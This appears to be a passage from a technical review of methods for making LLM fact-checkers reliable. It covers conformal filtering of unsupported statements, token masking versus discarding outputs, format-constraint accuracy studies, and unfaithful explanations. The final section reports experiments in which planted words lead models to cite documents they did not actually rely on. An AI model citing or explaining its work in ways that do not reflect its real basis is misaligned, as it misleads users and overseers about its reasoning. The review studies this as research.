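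The method also depends on accurate labels, because it guarantees support only as judged by the labeller. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared labels on 200 statements from biographies. Two graduate students agreed with each other on 73.0% of them, while GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, agreed with the students on 76.5% and 77.0%. The researchers reasonably conclude that the model is about as good a labeller as either student. However, because the students disagreed on 27% of the statements, a 95% guarantee is less exact than it sounds.

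The probability is also an average over responses, so easy topics can compensate for hard ones, and a 90% target does not mean that 90% of the statements in each response are supported. The guarantee covers only the list of statements left after filtering. Chen and colleagues have GPT-5 nano merge that list into a paragraph, and the model could add unsupported text again when it does so.

The guarantee holds even when the scores are inaccurate. With random scores, the method would still meet its target, but it would have to delete almost everything. The quality of the scores therefore mainly determines how much useful text remains.

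### Tests on questions that need several searches

In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) measured this drawback for question answering. Their system searched Wikipedia up to three times per question, using what it had found so far to write the next query. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answered 60 questions from each of three public collections: HotpotQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

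They scored each statement with a formula from an earlier system, Conformal-RAG:

R(c) = max(0, the highest value of sim(x, d) × sim(c, d) over all retrieved passages d)

Here c is the statement, x is the question, and sim is the cosine similarity between two texts after a small model has turned each into a list of numbers. The score is high when some passage resembles both the question and the statement.

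The model that wrote the answers also labelled the statements in them. When labelling, it was given the evidence and the correct answer. Rehman and Yeh used 30 questions for calibration and the other 30 for testing, and averaged the results over 100 different splits of the 60.

Without filtering, between 55.60% and 76.03% of responses were fully supported, depending on the model and dataset. With filtering, the range was 88.70% to 91.33% at the 90% target and 95.80% to 97.20% at the 95% target. But an empty response counts as fully supported, because it contains no unsupported statement. The next table therefore shows how much text remained after filtering, with the 90% target before the arrow and the 95% target after it.

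| Model and dataset | Statements kept | Responses with any text left | Fully supported, among those with text left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 32.39% → 8.35% | 60.57% → 22.00% | 87.06% → 90.83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 41.10% → 14.94% | 66.53% → 31.90% | 84.48% → 92.63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 40.52% → 28.17% | 63.03% → 51.40% | 85.44% → 93.78% |
| GPT-4o-mini, HotpotQA | 27.86% → 5.16% | 51.80% → 10.80% | 83.82% → 78.48% |
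| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 19.73% → 4.41% | 31.97% → 9.70% | 73.89% → 71.72% |
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 60.31% → 31.09% | 78.03% → 48.43% | 89.51% → 95.05% |

GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions is the worst case. At the 95% target, 96.43% of its responses counted as fully supported, but this includes the 90.30% that were empty. Only about 6% of questions got a non-empty, fully supported response, compared with at least 55.60% without filtering.

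A stricter threshold barely changed how reliable this model's remaining answers were. Of its responses that still had text after filtering, 70.28% were fully supported at the 80% target and 71.72% at the 95% target. This is probably because the score measures how closely a statement resembles the evidence. The false statement "*Oliver Twist* appeared in 1836" resembles a passage about the novel's publication almost as closely as a sentence with the correct date does. If some unsupported statements have very high scores, the filter can remove them only by removing nearly everything else.

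The responses hit their targets closely, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. With 30 calibration examples, k is 28 for the 90% target and 30 for the 95% target, so the theory predicts success rates of about 28/31 = 90.3% and 30/31 = 96.8%. Rehman and Yeh split the same 60 examples at random, which makes the two halves exchangeable by design. Their results confirm that the mathematics works under those conditions, which a fact-checker in daily use wouldn't meet.

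The small calibration set may also exaggerate how many statements must be removed to reach the 95% target. At that target, k equals 30, so the worst calibration response sets the threshold. For Llama 3.1 on HotpotQA, the share of statements kept fell from 20.16% at the 92.5% target to 8.35% at 95%. With 300 calibration examples, the threshold would be the 15th highest value, so one odd response would affect it much less.

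Searching several times per question does not seem to be the main cause of the losses. In a reference test with a single search, Llama 3.1 on HotpotQA kept 41.25% of its statements at the 90% target and 11.10% at the 95% target, only slightly more than with several searches. Rehman and Yeh draw no general conclusion from this comparison. With only 60 questions per dataset, an unfiltered rate of 65% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

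### The same filter with a newer model

In a follow-up, Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, let the model decide after each search whether to search again or stop, with three searches at most. They used Llama 3.1 8B again and OpenAI's much newer GPT-6 Luna. They also separate empty answers from supported ones with a simple formula:

P(S) = 1 − P(N) + P(N) × P(S | N)

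S is the event that every statement left in the response is supported, and N is the event that at least one statement is left. A filter that deletes everything has P(S) = 1 but P(N) = 0.

Multiplying the average rates for GPT-6 Luna gives a rough estimate of what happens to 100 questions. Some rows do not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

| Dataset | Filter | Fully supported answers | Answers with unsupported text | Empty answers |
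|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | none | 81 | 19 | 0 |
| HotpotQA | 90% target | 71 | 9 | 20 |
| HotpotQA | 95% target | 35 | 2 | 64 |
| Natural Questions | none | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| Natural Questions | 90% target | 43 | 8 | 49 |
| Natural Questions | 95% target | 15 | 2 | 83 |
| TriviaQA | none | 85 | 15 | 0 |
| TriviaQA | 90% target | 67 | 8 | 26 |
| TriviaQA | 95% target | 49 | 2 | 49 |

The filter removes most answers with unsupported text, but it also removes many good answers and does not seem to repair many bad ones. If it often deleted one bad statement and left a sound answer, the number of fully supported answers would rise. Even at the mildest target, 80%, that number rose by less than one point in two of the six combinations of model and dataset, and fell in the other four.

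Whether filtering is worthwhile depends on what happens to the empty answers. A newsroom whose staff would check those claims by hand might accept 20 empty answers out of 100 to halve the number of flawed ones. If 83 were empty, the staff would have to check most of the claims themselves. Both studies tested question answering, and nobody measured how the filter affects a fact-checker's verdicts.

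### Distractors and changed conditions

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when the new responses differ from the calibration set. They gave each model a reference text containing the information it needed, so poor retrieval could not affect the results. The tasks were writing biographies from Wikipedia pages, solving competition mathematics problems and answering questions from Natural Questions.

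In one test, the filter was calibrated on 50 human-labelled examples of GPT-4 text from Mohri and Hashimoto's work, then applied to text from smaller open models. The share of responses in which all remaining statements were correct sometimes fell below the target, especially at high targets and on mathematics. Calibrating on 50 examples from the model under test worked better. However, humans labelled the first calibration set and GPT-5 nano labelled the second, so the change of model may not explain the whole difference.

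Some scoring methods based on NLI models seemed to withstand the change when Qwen3-4B wrote the text, but they deleted many correct statements. They did not withstand it when Llama 3.2 3B wrote the text. Chen and colleagues conclude that users must collect calibration data with the same generator and scorer they will deploy.

The other main test used distractors, or plausible false statements, in the response. GPT-5 nano rewrote correct statements to contain errors that a model might make, and the researchers kept only the rewrites that a model judged it could have produced itself. They then replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the correct statements with distractors, but put none in the calibration set. Factuality dropped sharply as the share of distractors rose, and on mathematics it fell quickly even at 10%.

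The filter is sensitive to errors in the score because it has to catch every distractor in a response. If a response has two distractors and the score catches each one 90% of the time, independently, the filter would catch both in only 81% of such responses.

Chen and colleagues then added distractors to the calibration set too. When the test responses had 25% distractors, a calibration set with only 10% still left factuality well below the target. Raising the calibration set to 25% brought factuality back to the target, but many more responses ended up empty. In practice, nobody knows the right percentage in advance. The test is probably harsher than ordinary use because the distractors were chosen to be convincing, but fact-checkers work on subjects where convincing false statements are common.

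### Measures that count the lost information

The usual measure in this research, empirical factuality, is the share of responses in which every remaining statement is correct. Because it rewards empty responses, Chen and colleagues propose four additional measures:

- **Non-empty rate** is the share of responses with at least one statement left.
- **Non-vacuous empirical factuality** is empirical factuality among the non-empty responses only.
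- **Sufficient correctness** is the share of responses that still contain enough correct information to answer the question.
- **Conditional sufficient correctness** is the same share among responses that were sufficient before filtering, which separates damage by the filter from poor writing by the model.

In the Dickens example, the one statement left at the 90% target counts as non-empty and fully correct. But it doesn't show which book came first, so it would fail the test of sufficient correctness. A natural version of this measure for fact-checking would be whether the remaining explanation still justifies the verdict.

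A better score could reduce the losses, and computing it need not take much compute. On the biographies, a small NLI model that compared each statement with the whole reference text matched or beat language models that rated their confidence in each statement. On mathematics, the language models' ratings preserved more correct statements. Larger models were not consistently better at scoring statements, and Qwen3-0.6B did about as well as a 32-billion-parameter version. Giving language models the reference text, asking for a number instead of a yes or no, and averaging several ratings all helped. Asking them to reason step by step did not reliably help.

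Chen and colleagues report that the NLI model reduces computation by a factor of more than 100, but their estimates for processing the same amount of text give a factor of about 29 compared with gpt-oss-20b, the language model in their efficiency test. The difference could be due to having the language model rate each statement five times and averaging the results. Either saving makes it practical to check every statement, but at high targets all the scoring methods preserved few correct statements.

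### Statements that depend on one another

Deleting statements one at a time can also remove context that the remaining ones need. Suppose an explanation states that *The Pickwick Papers* appeared in 1836 and then that *Oliver Twist* followed a year later. If the filter deletes the first statement, the second may still be true, but the reader no longer knows what *Oliver Twist* followed. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore aims to keep a set of statements that is both coherent and factual.

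Omissions can mislead even when the remaining text reads smoothly. In the Facebook example, a filter might keep the statement that a post promises a dollar for every share but delete the statement that Facebook makes no such donations.

Short answers are another difficulty, because deleting an unsupported answer such as "1838" leaves nothing. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) replaces unsupported statements with less specific ones. This method could change "*Oliver Twist* appeared in 1838" to "*Oliver Twist* appeared in the 1830s", which the evidence supports. But it would not help with the Dickens claim, because both novels appeared in the 1830s.

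*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) samples whole responses that score well instead of editing individual statements. It reports that this produces more useful output than post-hoc filtering at the desired level of factuality, especially when statements depend strongly on one another.

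## How constraining and filtering differ in effect and cost

Developers can enforce a rule such as "copy only verbatim spans" by masking forbidden tokens during generation, deleting offending words afterwards, or discarding the output and having the model try again. All three methods can guarantee that the final text obeys the rule, but they change the output differently, and the choice between them can change a verdict.

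### Masking and discarding give different results

At each step, the model divides its probability between allowed and forbidden tokens. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call the allowed share the **feasible mass**. If A is the set of allowed tokens at step t, the feasible mass is

mₜ = Σ P(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over every token v in A

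If m is 1, the mask has no effect at that step. If m is 0.01, the model would have broken the rule 99 times out of 100 without the mask.

Masking removes the forbidden tokens and divides the probability of each allowed token by m. An output that obeys the rule therefore ends up with the probability

P_mask(y₁, …, yₙ) = P(y₁, …, yₙ) / (m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ)

Discarding divides by a single number. If V is the probability that an unrestricted output obeys the rule, each valid output ends up with

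P_discard(y₁, …, yₙ) = P(y₁, …, yₙ) / V

Discarding keeps the valid outputs in their original proportions because V is the same for every output, but masking changes those proportions because the product of the m values varies between outputs. Masking most increases the probability of outputs that required steps where the model gave the allowed tokens very little probability.

For example, suppose the first token is X with probability 0.9 and Y with probability 0.1. Suppose also, for simplicity, that any violation happens at the second step. Only 1% of the continuations of X obey the rule, compared with 90% of the continuations of Y. The mask allows both tokens because each can begin a valid output.

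| | Output starts with X | Output starts with Y |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first token | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Feasible mass at the second step | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Probability of starting this way and obeying the rule by chance | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| Share of outputs with masking | 0.009 / 0.01 = 90% | 0.09 / 0.9 = 10% |
| Share of outputs with discarding | 0.009 / 0.099 ≈ 9% | 0.09 / 0.099 ≈ 91% |

Reddy and colleagues quantify the distortion with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For masking, the divergence is the average over outputs of ln(1/m₁) + … + ln(1/mₙ), which in the example is 0.9 × ln(100) + 0.1 × ln(1/0.9) ≈ 4.2. For discarding, it is ln(1/0.099) ≈ 2.3, the lowest value possible for any method whose outputs all obey the rule.

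A smaller divergence does not always make a better fact-checker. Suppose a model is copying evidence for the publication date of *Oliver Twist*. If it starts with "Dickens", it usually goes on to write the paraphrase "Dickens published *Oliver Twist* in 1837". If it starts with "Oliver", it usually copies a real span. The evidence contains "Dickens" only in the sentence "Dickens was born in Portsmouth". With a verbatim mask, the model usually starts with "Dickens" and then has to copy the rest of that sentence, which is a real quote but doesn't help with the date. Discarding outputs that aren't verbatim works better here because it usually leaves the span about the novel.

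Suppose that X is the verdict "refuted", Y is "supported", and a quotation follows the verdict. The model almost always paraphrases after "refuted", because it has to combine two dates, but it can easily quote a sentence after "supported". Masking keeps "refuted" at 90%. With discarding, the verdict is "supported" in 91% of the remaining outputs, only because that verdict is easier to support with a quotation. A developer who discards outputs could avoid this by settling the verdict before asking for the quotation.

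### Grammar-aligned decoding

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Neural Information Processing Systems, 2024) aims for the same distribution as discarding, without relying on valid outputs to appear by chance. The method uses expected future grammaticality, which is the probability that the model will finish a given beginning in a way that follows the grammar (the rules for which texts are well formed). In the example above, this probability is 0.01 for X and 0.9 for Y. Multiplying each token's probability by it and rescaling gives 9% for X and 91% for Y, the same as discarding.

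Computing exactly how often each beginning leads to a valid text would require going through every possible continuation, so the paper's algorithm, ASAp, estimates it from samples. It starts with an overestimate. Each time a sample turns out to be invalid, the algorithm subtracts that sample's probability from the estimate and tries again. According to the paper, the outputs are often more probable under the original model than those from plain masking, which shows less distortion but not necessarily more correct answers.

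*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that ASAp's estimates can need thousands of samples before they start to converge. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp works well when a few errors account for most of the invalid probability, but slows down when there are many different errors, because it has to find each one. ASAp is probably slow when a model must copy evidence exactly, since the model can paraphrase a sentence in many ways and each paraphrase is an error.

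*TreeCoder* (Princis et al., 2025) compares ASAp with two alternatives that converge to the same distribution. Sequential Monte Carlo extends many partial outputs in parallel and periodically resamples them, which suits GPUs but takes more memory. Markov chain Monte Carlo repeatedly revises a finished output and can converge quickly on structured tasks. None of these papers tests fact-checking.

### Deletion can create new text

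Deleting words changes the output in another way. If D is the filter and z is the text after filtering, then

P_delete(z) = Σ P(y), summed over every output y for which D(y) = z

When a filter deletes words, the probability of the final text depends on how often the model writes the longer texts that are shortened to it, not on how likely the model was to write the final text. Suppose the model writes the earlier example "Oliver Twist, not published in 1836" 20% of the time but never writes it without "not". A filter that deletes "not" then puts the false phrase in 20% of outputs. Masking and discarding cannot introduce such a phrase, because they only return texts that the model could have written. Masking can still make a very unlikely text common, as with X, where it multiplied the probability of each valid output by 100.

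### Whether masks reduce accuracy

Several studies from 2026 have conflicting results on whether masking makes models less accurate. Most of their tests use JSON, a format with labelled fields that other programs can read, such as {"answer": "14"}. The mask forces the model to produce valid JSON but mostly doesn't restrict the content of the answer.

Reddy and colleagues conclude that masking considerably reduces accuracy. They tested six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Describing the JSON format in the prompt reduced accuracy by 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points, and adding the mask reduced it by a further 9.4 to 27.6 points.

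Their remedy, Draft-Conditioned Constrained Decoding, has the model write an unrestricted draft first, then produce the JSON under a mask with the draft in its context. The draft makes the required tokens more probable, which raises m and reduces the mask's distortion. Across four datasets and the same six models, average accuracy was 43.5% with a draft and 32.9% with masking alone.

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, also found losses across 15,000 outputs from three models with under 2 billion parameters each. Enforcing JSON, rather than only asking for it in the prompt, raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. On a calendar task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model filled in meeting requests correctly 91.5% of the time without the mask and 48.0% with it. Of the 104 failures with the mask, 102 had only the duration wrong,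 such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) attribute the loss of accuracy mainly to the prompt. They tested six open models on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles, in four output formats. Asking for a format reduced accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it with a mask reduced accuracy by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 already showed it without the mask.

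In the most recent study, *Constrained Decoding* (October 2026), Nguyen, Silva and colleagues argue that most apparent losses come from comparing different prompts and output formats. When they held both constant, masking matched or improved accuracy across their main comparisons of open models.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies score a correct answer in the wrong format. Reddy and colleagues publish results under two scoring rules, and the table combines their MATH500 accuracy figures, in per cent, to show how much the rule matters. The fourth column comes from their main comparison, whose prompt may differ slightly from the one used for the third.

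| Model | Plain prompt | Format in prompt, correct answers in any form | Format in prompt, only valid JSON counts | Format in prompt plus mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.2 | 50.3 | 30.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4 | 71.2 | 40.4 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 27.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.0 | 47.6 |

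The mask greatly lowers accuracy when any correct answer counts, but it makes little difference, and usually helps slightly, when only answers in valid JSON count. For Qwen2.5 7B, about 31% of the unmasked answers were correct but not in valid JSON. The mask fixed the format but raised the share of answers that were both valid and correct by only 3.2 points. Ray's main test shows the same pattern, with accuracy of 12.0% without the mask and 11.0% with it when only usable outputs count.

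Nguyen and colleagues support their view with a proof that uses the same formula as Reddy and colleagues. No m exceeds 1, so dividing a valid output's probability by a product of m values cannot lower it. Masking therefore cannot reduce expected accuracy if the prompt is the same, the correct answer obeys the rule, and invalid outputs count as wrong.

The proof is correct, but it compares masking only with no restriction. If the correct outputs in the earlier example are the valid ones that start with Y, accuracy is 9% with no restriction, 10% with masking and 91% with discarding. Masking does no harm by the proof's standard, but it is much less accurate than discarding.

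The same reasoning casts doubt on Ray's calendar result. Every unmasked output already passed the validity check, so a mask that allowed exactly the same outputs should hardly have changed them. Something else probably differed, such as the prompt, the order of the fields or how the decoding software behaved. The error was also confined almost entirely to one field, which suggests a specific fault. Ray found that one of the models scored differently in two decoding programs.

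Some of the largest gains in the October study come from its strict scoring. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Gemma2 9B's score in JSON rose from 0% to 86.7% when Nguyen and colleagues applied a mask, but only 0.2% of its unmasked answers had counted as readable. A common reason for rejection was that a model had wrapped correct JSON in a code block. On a letter puzzle where the models reasoned freely before writing a short JSON answer, enforcing the format alone improved accuracy by at most 1.2 points for nine of the ten models.

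Scoring does not fully explain why the studies report different losses. Lee and colleagues also accepted correct answers in the wrong format, yet they found much smaller losses than Reddy and colleagues. Their overall average hides some variation. On the same MATH500 problems in JSON, masking lowered scores by about 4.3 points on average and by 10.9 for the most affected model. These losses are still far smaller than the average of nearly 20 points in the table above. Reddy and colleagues tested older models, which may have had less training in producing JSON.

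It is also unclear how far the most capable models avoid the problem. Lee and colleagues found that three newer commercial models lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for a format. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) suggests that such tests were too easy. It reports a loss of 5.3 points for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, but each AIME exam has only 15 questions, so the estimate may be imprecise. *Capacity, Not Format* also cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

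The studies agree much more that developers should let the model reason before restricting its output. Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and reformat the answer in a second step, which significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. In a smaller test by Ray, restricting the format only after the model had solved the problem gave 40.7% accuracy, compared with 26.8% for restricting it from the start.

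The second step can still introduce errors. Reddy and colleagues analyzed four models and found that 72.9% to 83.6% of correct drafts led to a correct final answer, while at most 3.3% of incorrect drafts did.

### What carries over to copying evidence

The masking formula applies to any rule, but the accuracy figures for JSON probably don't apply directly to quotations. Lee and colleagues warn against extending their results to restrictions on correctness rather than presentation. A rule that quotations must be verbatim is partly a restriction on correctness, because it excludes invented text.

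It also requires less change in what the model writes. A model that would naturally begin "The answer is" gives little probability to an opening brace, so m starts very low. When the model is given the evidence and told to copy it, the right words already have high probability. This fits the CHyD tests, where the mask barely changed average answer quality. Larger losses are more likely where the model tends to paraphrase or starts on the wrong passage.

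A verbatim rule resembles Nguyen and colleagues' "validity constraint", which excludes answers that cannot be right. In the letter puzzle, the models had to join the last letters of four names. One model correctly listed o, y, a and a, but then answered "oya". When only four-letter answers were allowed, it answered "oyaa". This kind of rule improved accuracy by up to 17.4 points. A verbatim mask could correct a miscopied year in the same way.

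These gains depend on the correct answer satisfying the rule. A mask that allows only one short span excludes the two-date alignment needed for "was published before", so the proof does not apply in that case.

The closest test of a word ban like Zero-NatVer's is a small experiment by Nguyen and colleagues on film reviews. They prompted four models to label each review "Positive" or "Negative", but used a mask that allowed only alternatives such as "Good" and "Bad". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points. This test is probably harsher than Zero-NatVer's ban, because the mask excluded exactly the words the models were told to use. Zero-NatVer was more accurate with its constraints than without them.

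The advice to reason first is harder to apply. Zero-NatVer writes each alignment before the free-text explanation, so the model must choose the evidence before reasoning in writing about the chunk. Reversing the order might improve the choice of evidence, but it might also encourage post-rationalization, because a model that has already argued for a conclusion could look for a quotation that fits it. Nobody appears to have compared the two orders in a fact-checker.

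### What filters record and masks hide

A filter starts from the model's original text, so developers can save that text and count what the filter removes. Strong and colleagues could measure their 12.4% figure only because their mask let the model write unsupported tokens. With a fully verbatim mask, the same count would be zero for every model, even one that would have invented most of its evidence without the mask, so a newsroom using such a mask would not notice if a new version of its model became less reliable.

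Recording m at each step recovers some of this information, since 1 − m is the probability that the next token would have broken the rule. In the earlier example, for the token after "Oliver Twist, published in", m is 0.50 under the verbatim rule, which allows only 1837. Under Zero-NatVer's ban, m is 1, even though the wrong year 1838 has a probability of 0.30. A low m can therefore reveal a problem, but its absence is reassuring only if the rule is strict.

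The m values can also estimate how often the model would have obeyed the rule without the mask. Rearranging the formula for masking gives P(y) = P_mask(y) × m₁ × … × mₙ for every valid output y. Adding this up over all valid outputs gives

V = the average of m₁ × … × mₙ over masked outputs

For X and Y, the average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.099, which matches the earlier value. The estimate works only if the system draws tokens at random from the masked probabilities instead of always taking the most probable token. It can also be unreliable for long outputs, where a few rare cases may contribute most of the average.

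Harmless paraphrases also lower V, so even an accurate V would not measure the rate of hallucinated support. A filter's record also mixes paraphrases with invented support, but someone can read the deleted text and tell them apart. Developers who use a mask could make this check partly possible by also saving the most probable forbidden token at each step.

A high m does not mean that the answer is correct, either. Across drafts sampled for the same experiment, Reddy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between total log feasible mass and correct, valid answers. Their figures contradict their statement that models with larger increases in m had larger gains in accuracy. Adding a draft raised the average m of Llama 3.2 1B from 0.46 to 0.82, the largest increase, but raised its accuracy by only 6.0 points, which tied for the smallest gain. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, m rose only from 0.67 to 0.78,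 but accuracy rose by 19.6 points.

### Computing cost

Masking produces a valid output in one attempt, but checking the allowed tokens at each step takes time, as CHyD's doubled running time showed. In a timing test by Reddy and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B processed MATH500 in 0.15 minutes without restrictions, 1.57 minutes with a mask and 1.78 minutes with a draft and a mask. The mask made the run about ten times as long, and the draft added little more.

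Software can reduce this overhead by checking fewer tokens. The code generator in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) draws a token, checks it, and draws another only if the first breaks the rule. This was more than three times as fast as two methods that work out the allowed tokens in advance. Rejecting single tokens gives the same probabilities as masking, so it causes the same distortion, which only discarding whole outputs avoids.

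Discarding answers until one passes takes 1/V attempts on average, where V is the probability that an answer passes. This number is small for one quotation but can grow large for several. If 87% of quotations are verbatim, the rate of the best unmasked model in the CHyD tests, and errors are independent, an answer with five quotations is fully verbatim about half the time and takes two attempts on average. At 64%, the rate of the worst model, it takes more than nine. Deleting text needs only one attempt, and matching tokens against the evidence is fast, but deletion can remove the whole answer.

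A developer could combine these methods by letting the model quote freely, saving any quotation that does not match, and regenerating only that quotation with a mask. This would keep a record of the errors and still guarantee verbatim text, but it is untested.

### Access to hosted models

Unlike filtering and discarding, masking requires control over the probabilities at each step, which companies that run models on their own servers often don't provide. For this reason, the method in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) did not work with services such as OpenAI's.

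By 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI offered to apply certain masks themselves. Lee and colleagues could use JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX rules with OpenAI's models, but only JSON with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. A developer describes the format in advance, and the provider enforces it. This is less flexible than CHyD's step-by-step lookup in the evidence, and the developer doesn't get m unless the provider reports it separately.

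A JSON schema could still enforce a simple kind of quotation, because it can limit a field to a fixed list of strings. A developer could list every sentence of the evidence and have the model choose one. This would guarantee a verbatim sentence, but it would not allow shorter spans, and a long document might exceed the provider's limits. Lee and colleagues did not test this.

Developers should also check how well a particular model works with a provider's mask. An XML rule lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano on MATH-500 by 59.4 points, while asking for XML in the prompt lowered it by only 2.7. Under the rule, the model often wrote a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem. It scored 29.5%, while the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and rule. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model mainly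 on JSON.

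## Whether the verdict depends on the evidence the explanation shows

Masks and filters control the evidence text that a fact-checker displays. In Zero-NatVer, the verdict also depends on free text that is neither masked nor filtered.

### The keyword outside the proof

According to *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models*, the free-text explanations of the alignments need no restriction because the system only searches them for keywords, and they are "not used in the following stages or as part of the proof". The system does not pass the sentences themselves to the next stage, but it does pass on the keywords, which determine the operators it considers there.

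One keyword strongly affects the verdict. The table shows the possible outcomes when the automaton is in the "supported" state. "Not enough information" (NEI) is always possible because the system can fall back on independence.

| Signal | Operators considered | Possible states after this chunk |
|---|---|---|
| supports | equivalence, forward entailment | supported or NEI |
| refutes | negation, reverse entailment, alternation | refuted or NEI |
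| none | all five | supported, refuted or NEI |

After a keyword signals a direction, the system asks twenty or thirty yes/no questions about the pair. The answers can only confirm that direction or replace it with NEI. Later chunks can still change the state, but the verdict on a claim with a single doubtful chunk, like the Dickens claim, depends largely on that chunk's keyword.

When Strong and colleagues removed the signals, accuracy fell by 6.78 points on average, the largest drop in their four tests of individual components. The last column shows the accuracy of the same model, Llama3-8B, when asked directly for a verdict.

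| Dataset | With signals | Without signals | Loss in points | Direct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubHealth | 70.01% | 55.22% | 14.79 | 78.18% |
| Climate-FEVER | 51.12% | 43.66% | 7.46 | 58.58% |
| SciFact | 58.33% | 55.00% | 3.33 | 57.00% |
| Hover | 60.27% | 58.73% | 1.54 | 57.00% |

On PubHealth, the loss is 146 correct verdicts out of 987. Removing the signals must have changed at least that many verdicts, and probably more, because any wrong verdicts that became right would have offset some of the loss. Without the signals, Zero-NatVer would have been 13.57 points less accurate on PubHealth than the version of QA-NatVer that ran on the same model.

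Strong and colleagues added the signals because they thought the operator stage lacked context, and the size of the drop supports this. The keywords helped most on the two datasets where the direct verdict did better than the proof, and least on the two where the proof did better. Four datasets are too few to establish a pattern, but this is what one would expect if the keywords carry the model's judgement of the whole claim into the proof.

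The verdict therefore depends partly on text that no step checks against the evidence and that the proof does not show. This text must often be right, since the signals improve accuracy, and the model has the evidence in its input when it writes the text. But Llama 3 may also have learned in training whether a widely discussed health claim proved true, and a keyword recalled from training looks the same as one drawn from the evidence. Developers could try to tell the two apart by altering the evidence and checking whether the keyword changes. Strong and colleagues do not report such a test.

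Printing each signal next to its operator would at least show readers where free text narrowed the choice of operator, but printing the whole explanation could mislead them. In the Dickens example, the model writes "Refutes the expression, as Oliver Twist was published after The Pickwick Papers". The keyword comes before the reason, so the reason cannot have influenced the keyword, and the operators for this chunk would be the same even if the reason were nonsensical.

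*FaithLM*, by Chuang, Wang and colleagues, tests an explanation by contradicting its content, which should shift the model's prediction if the explanation is faithful. In Zero-NatVer, changing "refutes" to "supports" would change the available operators, but reversing the order of the two books in the reason would not. Most of the sentence would fail the test, even though one word of it directly affects the verdict.

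### Planting words in the wrong document

Tests of reliance usually change one thing and observe what else changes. Wallat and colleagues did this with citations. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents, and real users' questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Their test for post-rationalization works as follows:

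1. The model answers a question from five documents and cites them.
2. The researchers take a short statement from the answer, usually two to four tokens, such as "Emperor penguin".
3. They append it to a document that the model did not cite for that statement, and run the model again.
4. They check whether the model now cites the altered document for the statement.

The altered document contains the words but no real information about the question. Wallat and colleagues therefore take a citation to it as a sign that the model determined its answer first and then selected a document with matching words.

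The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited. The paper's abstract presents the highest figure as "up to 57% of the citations", which is broader than what the test measured. The 57% applies only to the relevant but previously uncited documents, and only to cases where the original statement reappeared in the second answer, which happened 63% to 70% of the time. Counting all cases, the model cited at most about 40% of these documents for the statement.

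The planted words were of the same kind in both tests, so word matching alone does not explain the gap between 12% and 57%. Command R+ first predicts which documents are relevant and which to cite, so it may have ruled out the random documents at that step. A relevant document with the right name appended may also have looked like a reasonable second source.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control that the original lacked. They also ran the model without the planted words and subtracted the result:

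effect of planting = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. It had to end every sentence with exactly one citation, and the planted text was always four consecutive words from the cited sentence. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the Ledger article was still in its input.

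The results for passages that were relevant but uncited varied considerably between datasets:

| Dataset | Source of the passages | Citations that moved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
| RAGTruth | web pages | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

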